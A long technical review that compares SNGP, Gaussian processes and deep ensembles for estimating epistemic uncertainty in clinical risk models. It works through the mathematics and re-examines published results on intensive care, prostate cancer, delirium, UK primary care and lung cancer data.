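There are several ways to approximate the posterior. Markov chain Monte Carlo draws many samples from it, which is accurate but slow. Variational inference picks the closest match from a convenient family of distributions. The Laplace approximation fits a normal distribution around the most probable value of each unknown, with a width that depends on how sharply the posterior curves at its peak. The model then averages the sigmoid over the approximate distribution of the logit to get the predicted risk, so the logit's variance can affect the reported risk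 as well as the uncertainty estimate.

Under the Laplace approximation, the variance also depends on the predicted risks. Each training patient contributes information in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is that patient's predicted risk. Suppose a new patient is identical to 100 training patients and the prior variance is 1. The posterior variance of the logit is then 1 / (1 + 100p(1 − p)), which is 0.04 if their predicted risk is 50% and 0.50 if it is 1%. The variance is larger at 1% because 100 such patients would have only about one event among them, which is too few to distinguish a risk of 0.5% from one of 2%.

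For a yes-or-no outcome, a high SNGP variance can mean that the patient is far from the training data, but it can also mean that the patient belongs to a well-represented group in which events are rare. Blattmann and colleagues describe the variance as depending solely on proximity to the training data, which is true of the regression formula. The effect of rare events on the variance was too small to notice in their artificial data, but many clinical events are rare enough for it to matter.

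### The cost of exact calculation

The formulas require the inverse of an N × N matrix. Computing it takes time proportional to N³, so doubling the number of patients makes the computation take eight times as long. For the 46,520 patients in MIMIC-III, the matrix has 2.2 billion entries and takes up about 17 gigabytes. For the 1.6 million Stanford patients whose records Lopez-Martinez and colleagues used, it would take up about 20 terabytes, and inverting it would take about 40,000 times as long as for MIMIC-III.

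Sparse approximations replace the full dataset with a much smaller set of M inducing points, which are artificial patients whose positions and values summarise the real ones. This reduces the number of steps in the main calculation from N³ to N × M². With 500 inducing points, the calculation for MIMIC-III needs almost 9,000 times fewer steps.

Sparse Gaussian processes need less computation than exact ones, but they can fail to revert to the prior mean away from the data. Liu and colleagues compared the two on a small artificial dataset with a gap in the middle. The exact version returned to its prior mean in the gap and at both ends, but the sparse version did not, and its predictions there depended on where the inducing points lay. They say that newer sparse methods may solve this problem.

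The cubic growth in computation matters less when a Gaussian process covers only one patient's measurements, which may number a few hundred. *An Improved Multi-Output Gaussian Process RNN with Real-Time Validation* (Futoma, Hariharan and colleagues, 2017) used one in this way to predict sepsis, following *Learning to Detect Sepsis with a Multitask Gaussian Process RNN Classifier* (2017). Hospital measurements come at irregular times. A monitor may record blood pressure every hour, while the laboratory measures lactate once a day. A recurrent neural network, however, normally expects a value for every measurement at every time step.

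In the sepsis model built by Futoma and colleagues, x is time and f(x) is the patient's physiological state. A multi-output Gaussian process has covariances between different measurements as well as between times, so a recent heart rate can help estimate a missing blood pressure. They used the process to fill gaps in the measurements and passed its values to a recurrent network, which classified the hospital stay as septic or not. They trained both parts together. The model substantially outperformed the clinical baselines, and they planned to show its predictions on a dashboard for a sepsis rapid response team.

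The variance in this model measures uncertainty about the patient's current state. If a laboratory value is three hours old and the length scale is one hour, the Gaussian process has almost no information about the present value. The variance does not measure whether the patient resembles earlier ones. A patient with complete, recent measurements in a combination absent from the training data would have a low variance, and the recurrent network would make its prediction without any measure of how far the patient is from the training data.

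### Learning which patients are similar

Distances between raw patient records are often uninformative. Suppose a model uses a single standardised measurement and a length scale of 1. The average squared distance between two random patients is 2, which gives a kernel value of 0.37. With 34 independent measurements, the number of features in the prostate cancer model of Blattmann and colleagues, the average squared distance is 68 and the kernel value is about 10⁻¹⁵. For a typical pair of patients, data from one then has almost no effect on the prediction for the other. A longer length scale raises the kernel value, but it can also make a dangerous difference in one measurement negligible.

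Deep kernel learning addresses this by passing the data through a neural network first. The network h turns a record into a shorter list of numbers, and the kernel compares those lists:

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖h(x) − h(x′)‖² / 2)

Training adjusts the network and the Gaussian process together, so measurements that help predict the outcome have more influence on the distance. Blattmann and colleagues list several medical models that combine the two, including models for grading diabetic retinopathy and estimating bone age from images, and a hybrid by Li and colleagues for health records.

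The weakness of this approach is feature collapse. Training rewards the network only for predicting outcomes, so it can discard any information that doesn't help to predict them. For example, if potassium was close to normal in every training patient, the network may learn to ignore it. A new patient with a lethal potassium level but otherwise ordinary values then gets nearly the same h(x) as thousands of training patients. The Gaussian process measures distance between values of h(x), so it calculates a low variance even though no training patient had a similar potassium level.

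*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates the problem on artificial data with two inputs and two classes. A Gaussian process applied directly to the inputs was uncertain wherever data were missing. With a 12-layer network in front of a Gaussian process layer, the uncertainty depended strongly on distance from the class boundary, so some points far from all the data had low uncertainty.

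### How SNGP works

Liu and colleagues designed the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) to prevent feature collapse. It limits how much the hidden layers can distort distances between inputs and replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process.

The limit relies on residual layers, which add a correction g(x) to their input instead of replacing it. Suppose that the corrections for two inputs never differ by more than α times the distance between those inputs, with α below 1. The layer can then shrink the distance to no less than 1 − α times its original size and stretch it to no more than 1 + α times. For n such layers in a row,

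(1 − α)ⁿ ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + α)ⁿ ‖x − x′‖

A function with both limits is bi-Lipschitz. The lower limit stops it from mapping different patients to the same point, and the upper limit stops it from turning trivial differences into large ones.

Spectral normalization keeps α small. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch an input. During training, the software estimates this norm and, if it exceeds a chosen bound c, scales the matrix down until the norm equals c. Choosing a c below 1 keeps α below 1 as well.

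For the output layer, Liu and colleagues use random Fourier features to avoid the N × N matrix. The layer computes D cosine waves with random frequencies W and random shifts b, which stay fixed during training:

φ(h) = √(2/D) cos(Wh + b)

The dot product of two patients' feature vectors approximates the RBF kernel value for h(x) and h(x′). The logit is a weighted sum of the features, φᵀβ, so only the weights β need a posterior distribution. With D features, the calculation requires a D × D matrix, whatever the number of patients. Liu and colleagues used 1,024 features for images, and Blattmann and colleagues used 4,096 for prostate cancer patients.

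The approximation has random errors. With 1,024 features, the kernel value for two distant patients is typically off by about 0.03, which is more than the true value of 0.01 for patients three units apart. Because cosine waves repeat, the errors can also produce ripples in the prediction far from the data, as Liu and colleagues saw in their test with the gap.

The Laplace approximation supplies the posterior of β. Ordinary training finds the most probable weights, and one further calculation during the last pass through the data gives their covariance matrix V:

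V⁻¹ = I + Σ p_i (1 − p_i) φ_i φ_iᵀ

The sum is over all training patients, where p_i is the predicted risk of patient i and φ_i denotes that patient's features. For a new patient, the model works as follows.

1. The hidden layers compute h(x).
2. The output layer computes the features φ.
3. The mean of the logit is φᵀβ.
4. The variance of the logit is φᵀVφ.
5. The predicted risk is the average of the sigmoid over a normal distribution with this mean and variance.

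The large network runs only once, in the first step. In a test on small photographs, Liu and colleagues measured 3.9 milliseconds per image for an ordinary network, 6.3 for SNGP and 38.1 for an ensemble of ten networks.

The July 2026 survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* still ranks SNGP among the strongest single-model methods and rates it as good as an ensemble at calibration and at detecting unfamiliar inputs. The original tests broadly support this, although neither method did well in some of them. In one, Liu and colleagues trained networks on DNA from ten classes of bacteria and measured how well the networks' uncertainty identified DNA from 60 classes discovered later. The AUROC was 0.640 for an ordinary network, 0.671 for an ensemble and 0.672 for SNGP.

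Liu and colleagues also tested the components separately, and spectral normalization made less difference than expected from the theory. On the bacteria, adding it to a network with a Gaussian process output raised the AUROC from 0.654 to 0.672. When they trained networks on ten types of object and tested them on photographs of other objects, the AUROC was 0.902 with or without spectral normalization. An ordinary network scored 0.893, so the whole improvement came from the Gaussian process output layer.

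### Where the guarantee weakens

The bi-Lipschitz limits can be extremely loose. With six layers and α = 0.1, the hidden distance between two patients is between 0.53 and 1.77 times the original. With α = 0.95, it can be anywhere from 0.00000002 to 55 times the original. Liu and colleagues recommend values of c from 0.95 to 1 for dense layers, the standard type in networks for tabular patient data. Most trained networks probably stay well away from these extremes, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

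Liu and colleagues did not always stay within the limits. Their image network needed a bound of c = 6 to remain accurate, and the theory gives no lower limit for that bound. For the language model BERT, they normalized only one layer near the output, because pre-training already seemed to preserve distances and further limits might have harmed the predictions. They also point out that a network that compresses its input into fewer numbers cannot preserve distances exactly, and that exact preservation is undesirable anyway because a very strict bound leaves the network too little freedom to learn. The choice of c therefore balances accuracy against preserving distances, and they recommend the smallest value that doesn't reduce accuracy.

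Even if SNGP preserved distances perfectly, they would only be distances in the input data, which may have little clinical meaning. *Towards Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (2025) explains that the distance between two patients is hard to define because records mix categories with continuous values, cover different lengths of time and contain different measurements. One abnormal heart rate may matter much less than one unexpected drug. A developer who changes the units or coding of a variable changes which patients are close together, and SNGP will preserve the new distances.

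Transformers cause a further problem. The same researchers built an SNGP transformer for intensive care records, in which each token represents one entry, such as a heart rate at a particular time. They applied spectral normalization to the feed-forward layers but kept standard attention because no bi-Lipschitz version was widely established. Attention updates each token with a weighted average of the tokens in the record, and the weights depend on products of token values. As those values grow, a small change in the input can have an ever larger effect on the output, so no fixed α covers all inputs, and without one the proof provides no upper or lower limit.

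Their network then averaged the tokens to summarise the patient, which discards distances. Heart rates of 70, 80 and 90 have the same mean as 40, 80 and 120, although the second patient is in much greater danger. Earlier layers may encode the variation so that it survives averaging, but the method does not ensure this.

The researchers raised both issues because their SNGP failed to detect some records they had deliberately scrambled. They suggested attention, averaging and the repetitive nature of intensive care data as possible causes, but did not test these explanations. They also cite newer forms of attention that limit how far distances can stretch. These could restore the guarantee for the attention layers if α stayed below 1, but the averaging would still need to be replaced.

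SNGP also leaves out some epistemic uncertainty by design. Its variance covers only the weights of the output layer and treats the hidden layers as known. Training again with a different random seed could produce different hidden layers and therefore different distances between patients, but the variance from the first run does not reflect this. The survey describes this as a failure to capture uncertainty between modes, the separate solutions that different training runs reach. Liu and colleagues recommend training several SNGPs and averaging them where resources permit. The intensive care team averaged four, which gives up part of the saving in computation.

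## Which method does better on clinical data?

Ensembles and SNGP predict clinical outcomes about equally well. Three studies that compared them directly on patient data found SNGP's uncertainty estimates more reliable. However, the same research group at Leipzig University ran all three, and two relied on artificially altered patient data.

No dataset records how much epistemic uncertainty a prediction should have, so researchers test the estimates indirectly. Some check whether uncertainty is higher for predictions that turn out to be wrong. Others alter patient records until they no longer resemble the training data, then count how many receive an uncertainty estimate above a threshold. A method can do well on one test and badly on the other, because wrong predictions often result from chance rather than a lack of data.

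### Gaussian processes on British health records

*Deep Bayesian Gaussian processes for uncertainty estimation in electronic health records* (Li, Rao and colleagues, 2021) covered far more patients than the later studies. It used records from general practices across the UK to predict whether a patient would receive a first diagnosis of heart failure, diabetes or depression within six months. The datasets held 788,880 patients for heart failure, 913,799 for diabetes and 1,453,012 for depression, of whom 8% to 16% had the diagnosis.

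All six of their models used the same transformer to turn a patient's diagnoses and medications into a list of numbers, but differed in which parts were probabilistic. Three were Bayesian neural networks, with distributions over the weights of the embeddings, the output layer or both. Two had an ordinary network followed by a sparse Gaussian process with 40 inducing points. The sixth, the team's own proposal, combined Bayesian embeddings with a Gaussian process output.

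The AUROC ranged from 0.933 to 0.945 for heart failure, 0.825 to 0.837 for diabetes and 0.765 to 0.782 for depression. A plain Gaussian process output gave the highest value on every task, but it beat the weakest model by at most 0.017.

To test the uncertainty estimates, the team drew 30 predictions for each patient and took their standard deviation. They then turned each patient's average prediction into a yes or no, using a 50% cutoff, and compared the standard deviations of right and wrong answers. In the Bayesian networks with probabilistic embeddings and in the hybrid, wrong answers had larger standard deviations, as the team wanted. In the plain Gaussian process models, either the difference wasn't clear or right answers had the larger standard deviations.

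This is weak evidence against Gaussian processes, because the test doesn't suit a method that measures distance from the training data. A patient whose true risk is close to 50% will often end up on the wrong side of the cut-off, even if the model has learned from many similar patients. A given small spread in the logits also produces about five times as much spread in the risk at 50% as at 95%, so a model can pass the test partly by measuring how close a prediction is to the cut-off. The plain models also had no protection against feature collapse, which SNGP was designed to prevent.

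The hybrid was less consistent than the paper's summary suggests. Li and colleagues scored how well each model's standard deviations separated wrong answers from right ones, where higher is better. For positive predictions of diabetes, the hybrid scored 0.105, while the two Bayesian networks scored 0.585 and 0.427. The team called the Bayesian networks "slightly better" here, which understates the gap. The hybrid's clearest advantage was that its most confident predictions were more accurate than those of the other models, but it overestimated the risk of all three diseases.

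The choice of patients limits what we can learn from the study about epistemic uncertainty. Every patient had at least three years of records and ten different diagnosis codes, so the study left out people with short or sparse histories, for whom a model's uncertainty should be highest. The results also don't settle whether an ensemble or a Gaussian process is better, because none of the six models was an ensemble of separately trained networks.

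### Altered intensive care records

*Towards Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* describes one of the first direct comparisons of the two methods on patient data. The Leipzig team predicted which intensive care patients would die in hospital, using 17 kinds of measurement taken in the first 48 hours for 21,139 patients in MIMIC-III. Their ensemble had eight transformers of various sizes. For SNGP, they averaged the predictions and the uncertainty estimates of four transformers, also of various sizes.

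The ensemble had an AUROC of 0.858 and an AUPRC of 0.532, while SNGP had 0.855 and 0.521. These differences are well within the reported error ranges. A recurrent network from an earlier study of the same task also reached an AUROC of 0.855. Limiting how far the hidden layers could distort distances therefore did little or no harm to SNGP's predictions.

The team then created unfamiliar patients in two ways. In the first, they replaced some entries in a record with random numbers, which are easy to recognise individually. In the second, they replaced entries with ones from other patients, so each entry was realistic but the combination might not be. The altered share of a record ranged from almost nothing to all of it.

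For each method, the team set a threshold at the 70th percentile of uncertainty among the unaltered test patients, and counted an altered record as missed if its uncertainty fell below that threshold. When the altered records contained entries from other patients, the ensemble missed 33.7% of them and SNGP missed 22.3%. When they contained random numbers, the ensemble missed 1.62% and SNGP missed under 0.7%.

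A threshold at the 70th percentile also flags 30% of ordinary test patients, by definition. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, 20 of whom are as unusual as the records with swapped entries. The ensemble would flag about 13 of the 20 and SNGP about 16, but each would also flag 294 of the other 980. With either method, about 95% of the flags would be for ordinary patients. Some of those flags might be justified, since real test patients can be unusual too, but few clinicians would want a warning on nearly a third of their cases.

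The team chose this threshold because they thought safety-critical work should tolerate less uncertainty. A hospital might prefer a higher threshold that flags only 5% of ordinary patients. Both methods would then miss more altered records, and the gap between them could grow or shrink, so results at one threshold can't show which method would be better at another.

The ensemble's rarest failures are the most worrying, because they involve records that are clearly abnormal and should be flagged. The ensemble missed some records in which more than half of the entries were random numbers, and it sometimes gave a low uncertainty to a record made up almost entirely of random or swapped entries. SNGP reliably detected the records with many random entries.

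Missing a record with swapped entries is often less serious. If one patient's heart rate of 82 replaces another's 85, the record has hardly changed, but the test still counts it as unfamiliar. Intensive care records consist largely of frequent, repetitive measurements like this. The Leipzig team acknowledge that the share of altered entries is only weakly related to epistemic uncertainty. The figures of 33.7% and 22.3% therefore probably overstate how often the methods fail on genuinely unusual patients. The difference between the two figures is more informative, because both methods were tested on the same kinds of alteration.

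SNGP's advantage may also come partly from the ensemble having only eight networks. A spread calculated from so few predictions is imprecise and can make some unusual patients look ordinary.

### Delirium, and the trouble with artificial patients

The Leipzig group ran a similar comparison on hospital patients at risk of delirium, a state of acute confusion. Their baseline was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. All three models had an AUROC of about 0.90. The team again altered records by swapping or randomising their values, and SNGP again detected more of the altered records.

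| Altered records | Detected by the ensemble | Detected by SNGP |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, swapped entries | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| Intensive care, random entries | 98.4% | over 99.3% |
| Delirium, swapped values | 68.8% | 82.4% |
| Delirium, random values | 86.0% | 92.2% |

Detection rates depend on the data and the threshold, so the rows for delirium and intensive care aren't directly comparable. Within each row, SNGP has the higher detection rate, by 11 to 14 percentage points for swapped data and by about 1 to 6 for random data. This makes it unlikely that the intensive care result was a fluke of one dataset, but a weakness of both studies is that the researchers invented the unusual patients.

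In *Towards Trustworthy AI in Healthcare*, the team say they don't know how relevant their altered records are to real patients, because swapping entries can combine facts that can't both be true. A record might describe a patient as both unresponsive and talking normally. They note that such inconsistencies usually come from data entry errors, not from disease.

The tests therefore mainly show how well each method detects corrupted records. That is useful in a hospital, where staff mistype values and mix up samples. But a simple rule that rejects impossible values would catch many random entries without any uncertainty estimate, and neither study measures how much a neural network adds to such a rule.

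The patients who matter most for epistemic uncertainty have correct and consistent records, but they may have a rare disease or come from an unfamiliar hospital. A better test would leave a real group of patients out of the training data and check whether the model is more uncertain about them. Liu and colleagues ran this kind of test on newly discovered bacteria, and the ensemble and SNGP did almost equally well. SNGP's lead in Leipzig may therefore depend partly on how the team made their outliers.

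### Deaths from prostate cancer

Blattmann and colleagues tested whether uncertainty was related to prediction quality in real patients rather than artificial ones. From about 77,000 men in a US cancer screening trial, they selected 7,664 who were diagnosed with prostate cancer during the trial and had complete follow-up. Of these, 536 died of prostate cancer within 13 years. Another 2,474 died of other causes, and the team grouped them with the survivors.

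The team compared an ensemble of 500 networks with a Bayesian neural network and SNGP. They divided the men into six parts, trained on four, used one to decide when to stop training, and tested on the last, rotating the parts so that every man was in a test set once.

| Measure | Ensemble | Bayesian network | SNGP |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.857 | 0.863 | 0.863 |
| AUPRC | 0.423 | 0.420 | 0.420 |
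| Expected calibration error | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.011 |

The AUROCs varied more between test sets than between models. Blattmann and colleagues report identical AUROCs and AUPRCs for the Bayesian network and SNGP, down to the standard deviations. This may be a coincidence or a copying error, but they also describe the performance of all three models as virtually identical. Someone choosing a model by the usual measures would have had no reason to prefer any of them.

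The epistemic estimates, taken from the variance of the logits, were very different. The team ranked the men by this variance and calculated the negative log-likelihood in a window that covered a third of them and moved up the ranking one man at a time. As uncertainty rose, predictions got worse with SNGP but better with the ensemble and the Bayesian network. If a hospital used this ensemble and sent the most uncertain third of patients to a specialist, the specialist would get the patients for whom the model's predictions were already best.

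The ensemble often gave its highest uncertainty to men with predicted risks close to 0 or 100%, probably because training does little to constrain the exact logit there. With 500 networks, an imprecise estimate of their disagreement cannot explain this, so the problem lies in what the disagreement measures.

However, negative log-likelihood is an imperfect test of epistemic uncertainty. Suppose a model predicts a 1% risk for a group of unusual men whose true risk is 3%. Their average negative log-likelihood is 0.15. A group with a correct and well-supported prediction of 30% averages 0.61, four times as much, purely because its outcomes are more random. A perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty would assign more uncertainty to the first group, and would therefore score worse on this test.

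Another result from Blattmann and colleagues supports this concern. They also calculated what they call total uncertainty, which for an ensemble is the gap between the average logit and the log-odds of death across all patients. A smaller gap means more uncertainty. This measure ignores disagreement between the networks, but it ranked negative log-likelihood almost perfectly for all three models. Much of the variation in negative log-likelihood therefore follows from the predicted risk alone.

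SNGP may have passed the test partly for a similar reason. Men with advanced cancer are probably rarer in the data and harder to predict than men with early cancer, so a measure of rarity would rise with the prediction error even if the lack of data caused none of the error. Blattmann and colleagues recognised that real data could mix up these effects, so they built an artificial dataset to separate them.

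### Simple data with a known answer

The artificial dataset has two inputs and two classes. The true probability of each class changes steadily along one input, and the number of training points changes along the other. A good epistemic estimate should depend only on the number of nearby points. An estimate that also changed with the class probabilities would be partly measuring chance rather than lack of data. The researchers trained the three models on this dataset and tested them on points spread evenly across both inputs.

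SNGP's uncertainty followed the density of the training data closely and was almost unrelated to the amount of noise in the outcomes. The uncertainty estimates from the ensemble and the Bayesian network depended strongly on the noise and only weakly on the density. They were highest where the predicted probabilities were most extreme, as they had been for the prostate cancer patients.

The earlier Leipzig study used two other artificial datasets, also with two inputs each. In one, the points form two interlocking crescents, and in the other, vertical stripes with gaps between them. The team trained an ensemble of 27 networks and a set of nine SNGPs, then placed test points at a distance from all the training data. They set the threshold to flag 10% of ordinary points. SNGP detected every distant point. The ensemble missed many points between the crescents and almost all points between the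 stripes, although its ordinary predictions were about as accurate as SNGP's.

Data with two inputs suit SNGP, because the straight-line distance between two points has an obvious meaning there and the researchers defined "far from the data" in much the same way as SNGP's kernel does. Patient records have dozens of inputs and no agreed measure of distance. SNGP scored perfectly on the stripes but missed 22.3% of swapped records in intensive care, which shows how much of its advantage can disappear. But having only two inputs doesn't make the task especially hard for an ensemble, so the ensemble's failure there is harder to explain away.

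### Why reviewers still recommend ensembles

The most recent review of a related field makes a different recommendation. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications*, de Jong, Sburlea and Valdenegro-Toro (2026) examined 53 papers, nearly all about electrical recordings of the heart, brain or muscles and similar signals. They conclude that deep ensembles "may be considered state-of-the-art" for estimating epistemic uncertainty. They recommend combining an ensemble with a correction such as temperature scaling, and know of no method that consistently does better.

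The disagreement with Leipzig is smaller than it looks. The review appeared in August 2026 but covers work from before 2024, so it includes none of the three Leipzig studies. Its list of methods also omits SNGP. Gaussian processes of any kind appear in only three of the papers it covers. Only one of these, on controlling a computer with brain signals, also used an ensemble, and its best uncertainty estimates came from a third method.

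The high rating for ensembles rests largely on results from computer vision. Among the biosignal papers, the main support is a study by Xia and colleagues, who altered the test data in various ways for tasks such as detecting abnormal heart rhythms. Ensembles performed better than Monte Carlo dropout on the altered data. This is a good reason to choose an ensemble over dropout, but it doesn't show how ensembles compare with SNGP. De Jong and colleagues say they found few comparisons between methods.

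They also want every study to include an ordinary single network, because its predicted risks are often a good guide to uncertainty and require no extra computation. That advice applies to the Leipzig studies too. The intensive care study compares the ensemble and SNGP with other networks for accuracy, but doesn't test how many altered records a single network's predicted risks would have revealed.

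The two groups do disagree about whether any current method can reliably separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty in classification. de Jong and colleagues argue that none can, citing experiments on several datasets and methods in which the two estimates rose and fell together. Blattmann and colleagues claim that SNGP does separate them, based on one artificial dataset. That is too little evidence to overturn the broader finding, but enough to justify testing SNGP on more data.

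The Leipzig results also weaken one of the review's suggestions. De Jong and colleagues advise measuring the variance of the logits instead of the probabilities to make the epistemic estimate less dependent on noise. Blattmann and colleagues used this measure, and in their ensemble it still depended mainly on noise.

The Leipzig findings apply to ordinary ensembles, whose members train independently. The intensive care team say that newer kinds of ensemble might have done better, and Blattmann and colleagues mention methods that push the networks towards different functions during training. None of the three comparisons includes these methods, but they do cover ordinary ensembles, which the review recommends and which are the easiest kind for a hospital's developers to build.

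The same five people wrote the intensive care and prostate cancer studies, and they say they want to move medicine away from methods they consider flawed and towards ones like SNGP. This doesn't make their results wrong, and they stress that they are not claiming a final ranking. But the results depend on choices such as the threshold, the type of alteration and the measure of uncertainty, and researchers who preferred ensembles might have chosen differently.

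### SNGP on lung cancer slides

In *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used SNGP to distinguish two types of lung cancer on microscope slides. They trained and tested their models on one public collection, then tested them again on a separate one. The second test is closer to what happens when a hospital installs a model than any test with altered records.

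Zhang and colleagues used the same image network throughout to compare SNGP with an ordinary version, Monte Carlo dropout, and a version in which only the last layer was Bayesian. On the first collection, SNGP classified 87.5% of patients correctly, compared with 84.3% for the ordinary network, and its AUROC was 0.950 versus 0.926. On the second collection, its accuracy was 7.2% higher than the ordinary network's and 4.9% higher than dropout's. In Leipzig, SNGP did not improve accuracy. One likely reason is that the Leipzig team compared it with an ensemble rather than with single networks, as Zhang and colleagues had done, and averaging several networks usually improves their predictions.

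Zhang and colleagues then let each model output "uncertain" when it couldn't distinguish the two cancers. They used conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible answers large enough to include the right one at a chosen rate. With an allowed error rate of 1%, SNGP gave a single correct answer for about 30 more patients in the second collection than dropout did, an 84% increase. The two methods gave similar numbers of single wrong answers.

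The team also simulated a plausible laboratory mistake by giving a slide of healthy lung tissue to a model trained only on the two cancers. The ordinary models could label such slides as cancer. The full system, which combined SNGP with conformal prediction and a filter for ambiguous parts of the slide, reliably detected them. Because these outliers were real tissue, the result is stronger evidence than the detection of random numbers, but it comes from images and may not carry over to health records.

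Zhang and colleagues did not compare SNGP with an ensemble of separately trained networks. They considered repeated predictions too computationally demanding because software divides each slide into hundreds or even tens of thousands of tiles, and every network would have to process every tile. Their results and those of Xia and colleagues therefore show that SNGP and ensembles can both outperform dropout, but not which of the two is better. Training five networks on the same slides would be enough for a first independent answer.

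## Why do ensembles stay confident where they have no data?

An ensemble can reveal a lack of data only if its members make different predictions for unfamiliar patients. By 2020, tests on intensive care records had shown that the members often don't. The Leipzig group later proposed several plausible reasons, but nobody has proved them for the kinds of network used in the group's studies.

### Early warnings from intensive care

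Meijerink, Cinà and Tonutti (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Classification and Risk Prediction on Medical Tabular Data*, used data from 21,139 intensive care stays in MIMIC-III to predict hospital deaths. Their ensemble had five small networks. To test it on out-of-distribution patients, they left a real group out of the training data, such as people with a particular disease, one sex, one ethnic group or everyone admitted as an emergency. They used the AUROC to measure how often uncertainty was higher for a patient from the missing group than for an ordinary test patient.

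For most groups the ensemble's AUROC was close to 0.5, so its uncertainty identified them no better than chance. Emergency admissions got higher uncertainty, but planned admissions got lower uncertainty than ordinary test patients, although the training data contained no planned admissions. The team also imitated faulty sensors and typing errors by multiplying one measurement by 10 or 1,000 for every test patient, which made the ensemble more certain on average.

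A variational autoencoder did better. This network compresses a patient's record into a few numbers and then reconstructs the record from them, so a poor reconstruction suggests an unfamiliar patient. Its AUROC was above 0.5 for every missing group, though only slightly for some, and it was the only method that reliably detected the corrupted measurements.

However, Meijerink and colleagues measured uncertainty as the entropy of the average prediction, not as disagreement between the networks. This entropy depends only on the predicted risk. Patients with planned admissions probably had low predicted risks, so their entropy would be low whether or not the networks had been trained on similar patients.

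The team also saw a strength in the ensemble. It was more uncertain about emergency admissions, whose deaths it predicted relatively poorly, and confident about planned admissions, whose deaths it predicted very well. They thought this match between confidence and accuracy was probably the property that mattered most. A clinician might agree, but nothing in the method guarantees the same match for the next unfamiliar group.

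*Trust Issues* (Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà, 2020), a follow-up later that year, measured disagreement directly, using the standard deviation of the predicted risks and the mutual information. It also added eICU, a collection of 38,072 stays at hospitals across the US. None of the methods, including a simpler autoencoder, detected any group missing from the training data except newborns, who differed from the training patients in more measurements than any other group did. When the team multiplied one measurement by up to 10,000, most methods did worse than chance, and they got worse as the factor increased.

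The follow-up also contradicted the earlier reassuring result on emergency admissions. The methods barely beat chance at identifying these patients, and the AUROC for predicting their deaths was only 0.71 to 0.74, compared with about 0.85 for patients in general. A hospital in that position would receive poor predictions with no warning. Ulmer and colleagues also tried to include Gaussian processes, but these did not scale to the full dataset and gave no useful results on parts of it.

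### Why extreme values can produce certainty

Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, gave a mathematical explanation for the results with corrupted measurements. It applies to networks built from ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and the logit is a linear function of the inputs within each region.

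If one measurement keeps increasing while the others stay the same, the input eventually enters a region it never leaves, because the regions are convex and finite in number. There the logit changes linearly towards plus or minus infinity, so the sigmoid brings the risk close to 100% or 0% and further increases barely change it. The same happens in every member of an ensemble, so the variance of the risks, the entropy and the mutual information approach fixed values as the measurement moves further from the data.

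In the records that Lindenmeyer and colleagues used, body temperature averaged 37.0°C with a standard deviation of 0.84°C, so a mistyped value of 100°C is 75 standard deviations too high. Suppose, for example, that five networks all have a logit of −2 at the average temperature, and that their logits rise by 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 per standard deviation. At 39.5°C they predict risks from 20% to 45%, with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. At 100°C all five predict risks above 99.999%, with almost no disagreement.

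Meijerink and colleagues point out that an extreme prediction can be reasonable in such a case. If risk rises with temperature, it makes sense to predict a very high risk for a patient whose temperature is recorded as an impossible 100°C. But if the ensemble's members all agree on that prediction, the typing error would go unnoticed.

The theorem shows that uncertainty stops changing, but not that it is low. If one of the five logits fell with temperature instead of rising, four risks would level off at 100% and one at 0%. The mutual information would then be 0.50 nats, more than four times the earlier value for patient B. The theorem also does not cover the variance of the logits, which grows from 0.18 at 39.5°C to about 112 at 100°C in the original example.

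It also requires every input to affect the logit in the final region, and it doesn't apply to categorical inputs such as sex or diagnosis. Most importantly, it concerns values so extreme that a simple range check would catch many of them. It therefore doesn't explain the failures with real groups of patients.

### Thirty-three transformers at equal risk

Lindenmeyer and colleagues looked for one in January 2024. They tested their ensemble of 33 transformers on the same selection of MIMIC-III stays that the Amsterdam team had used. It predicted hospital deaths with an AUPRC of 0.554 and an AUROC of 0.868, compared with 0.870 for the best earlier model on this benchmark. After a final correction, the predicted risks closely matched the observed death rates.

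The researchers reasoned that if an uncertainty measure identifies predictions with little support, removing those predictions should improve performance. They ranked the test patients by uncertainty, discarded the most uncertain half and calculated the AUROC for the rest. They then repeated the analysis, comparing only patients with similar predicted risks.

| Uncertainty measure | Change in AUROC | Change at equal predicted risk |
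|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the average risk | +0.075 | not reported |
| Mutual information | +0.056 | +0.014 |
| Variance of the logits | −0.056 | +0.006 |

Discarding patients by entropy improved the AUROC most, even though entropy ignores disagreement between ensemble members. It removes patients with middling risks, which makes the others easier to rank. For example, if 100 patients have a risk of 10%, 100 have 50% and 100 have 90%, and all these risks are correct, the AUROC is 0.86. Without the middle group it rises to 0.90, although every prediction was equally well supported.

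Mutual information had a similar advantage. As the example of patient C suggested, it tended to be lower for predicted risks close to 0 or 100% and higher for risks in between. To remove this effect, the researchers sorted patients into groups with similar predicted risks and replaced each patient's uncertainty with its rank within the group. Discarding the top half by rank then removes the most uncertain half of every group without changing the mix of predicted risks.

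The gain from mutual information then fell from 0.056 to 0.014. Three quarters of the apparent benefit of measuring disagreement had come from the predicted risk, which a single network also provides. For a transformer with two Bayesian layers, the gain fell from 0.037 to 0.002. The team concluded that, at equal risk, discarding patients by disagreement was little better than discarding them at random.

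The variance of the logits had the opposite problem. It was highest for risks close to 0 and 100%, so discarding the patients with the highest variance removed those who were easiest to tell apart. In the example above, discarding both outer groups would leave 100 patients with identical risks and an AUROC of 0.5. Among patients with equal predicted risk, using this variance did no harm but had almost no benefit.

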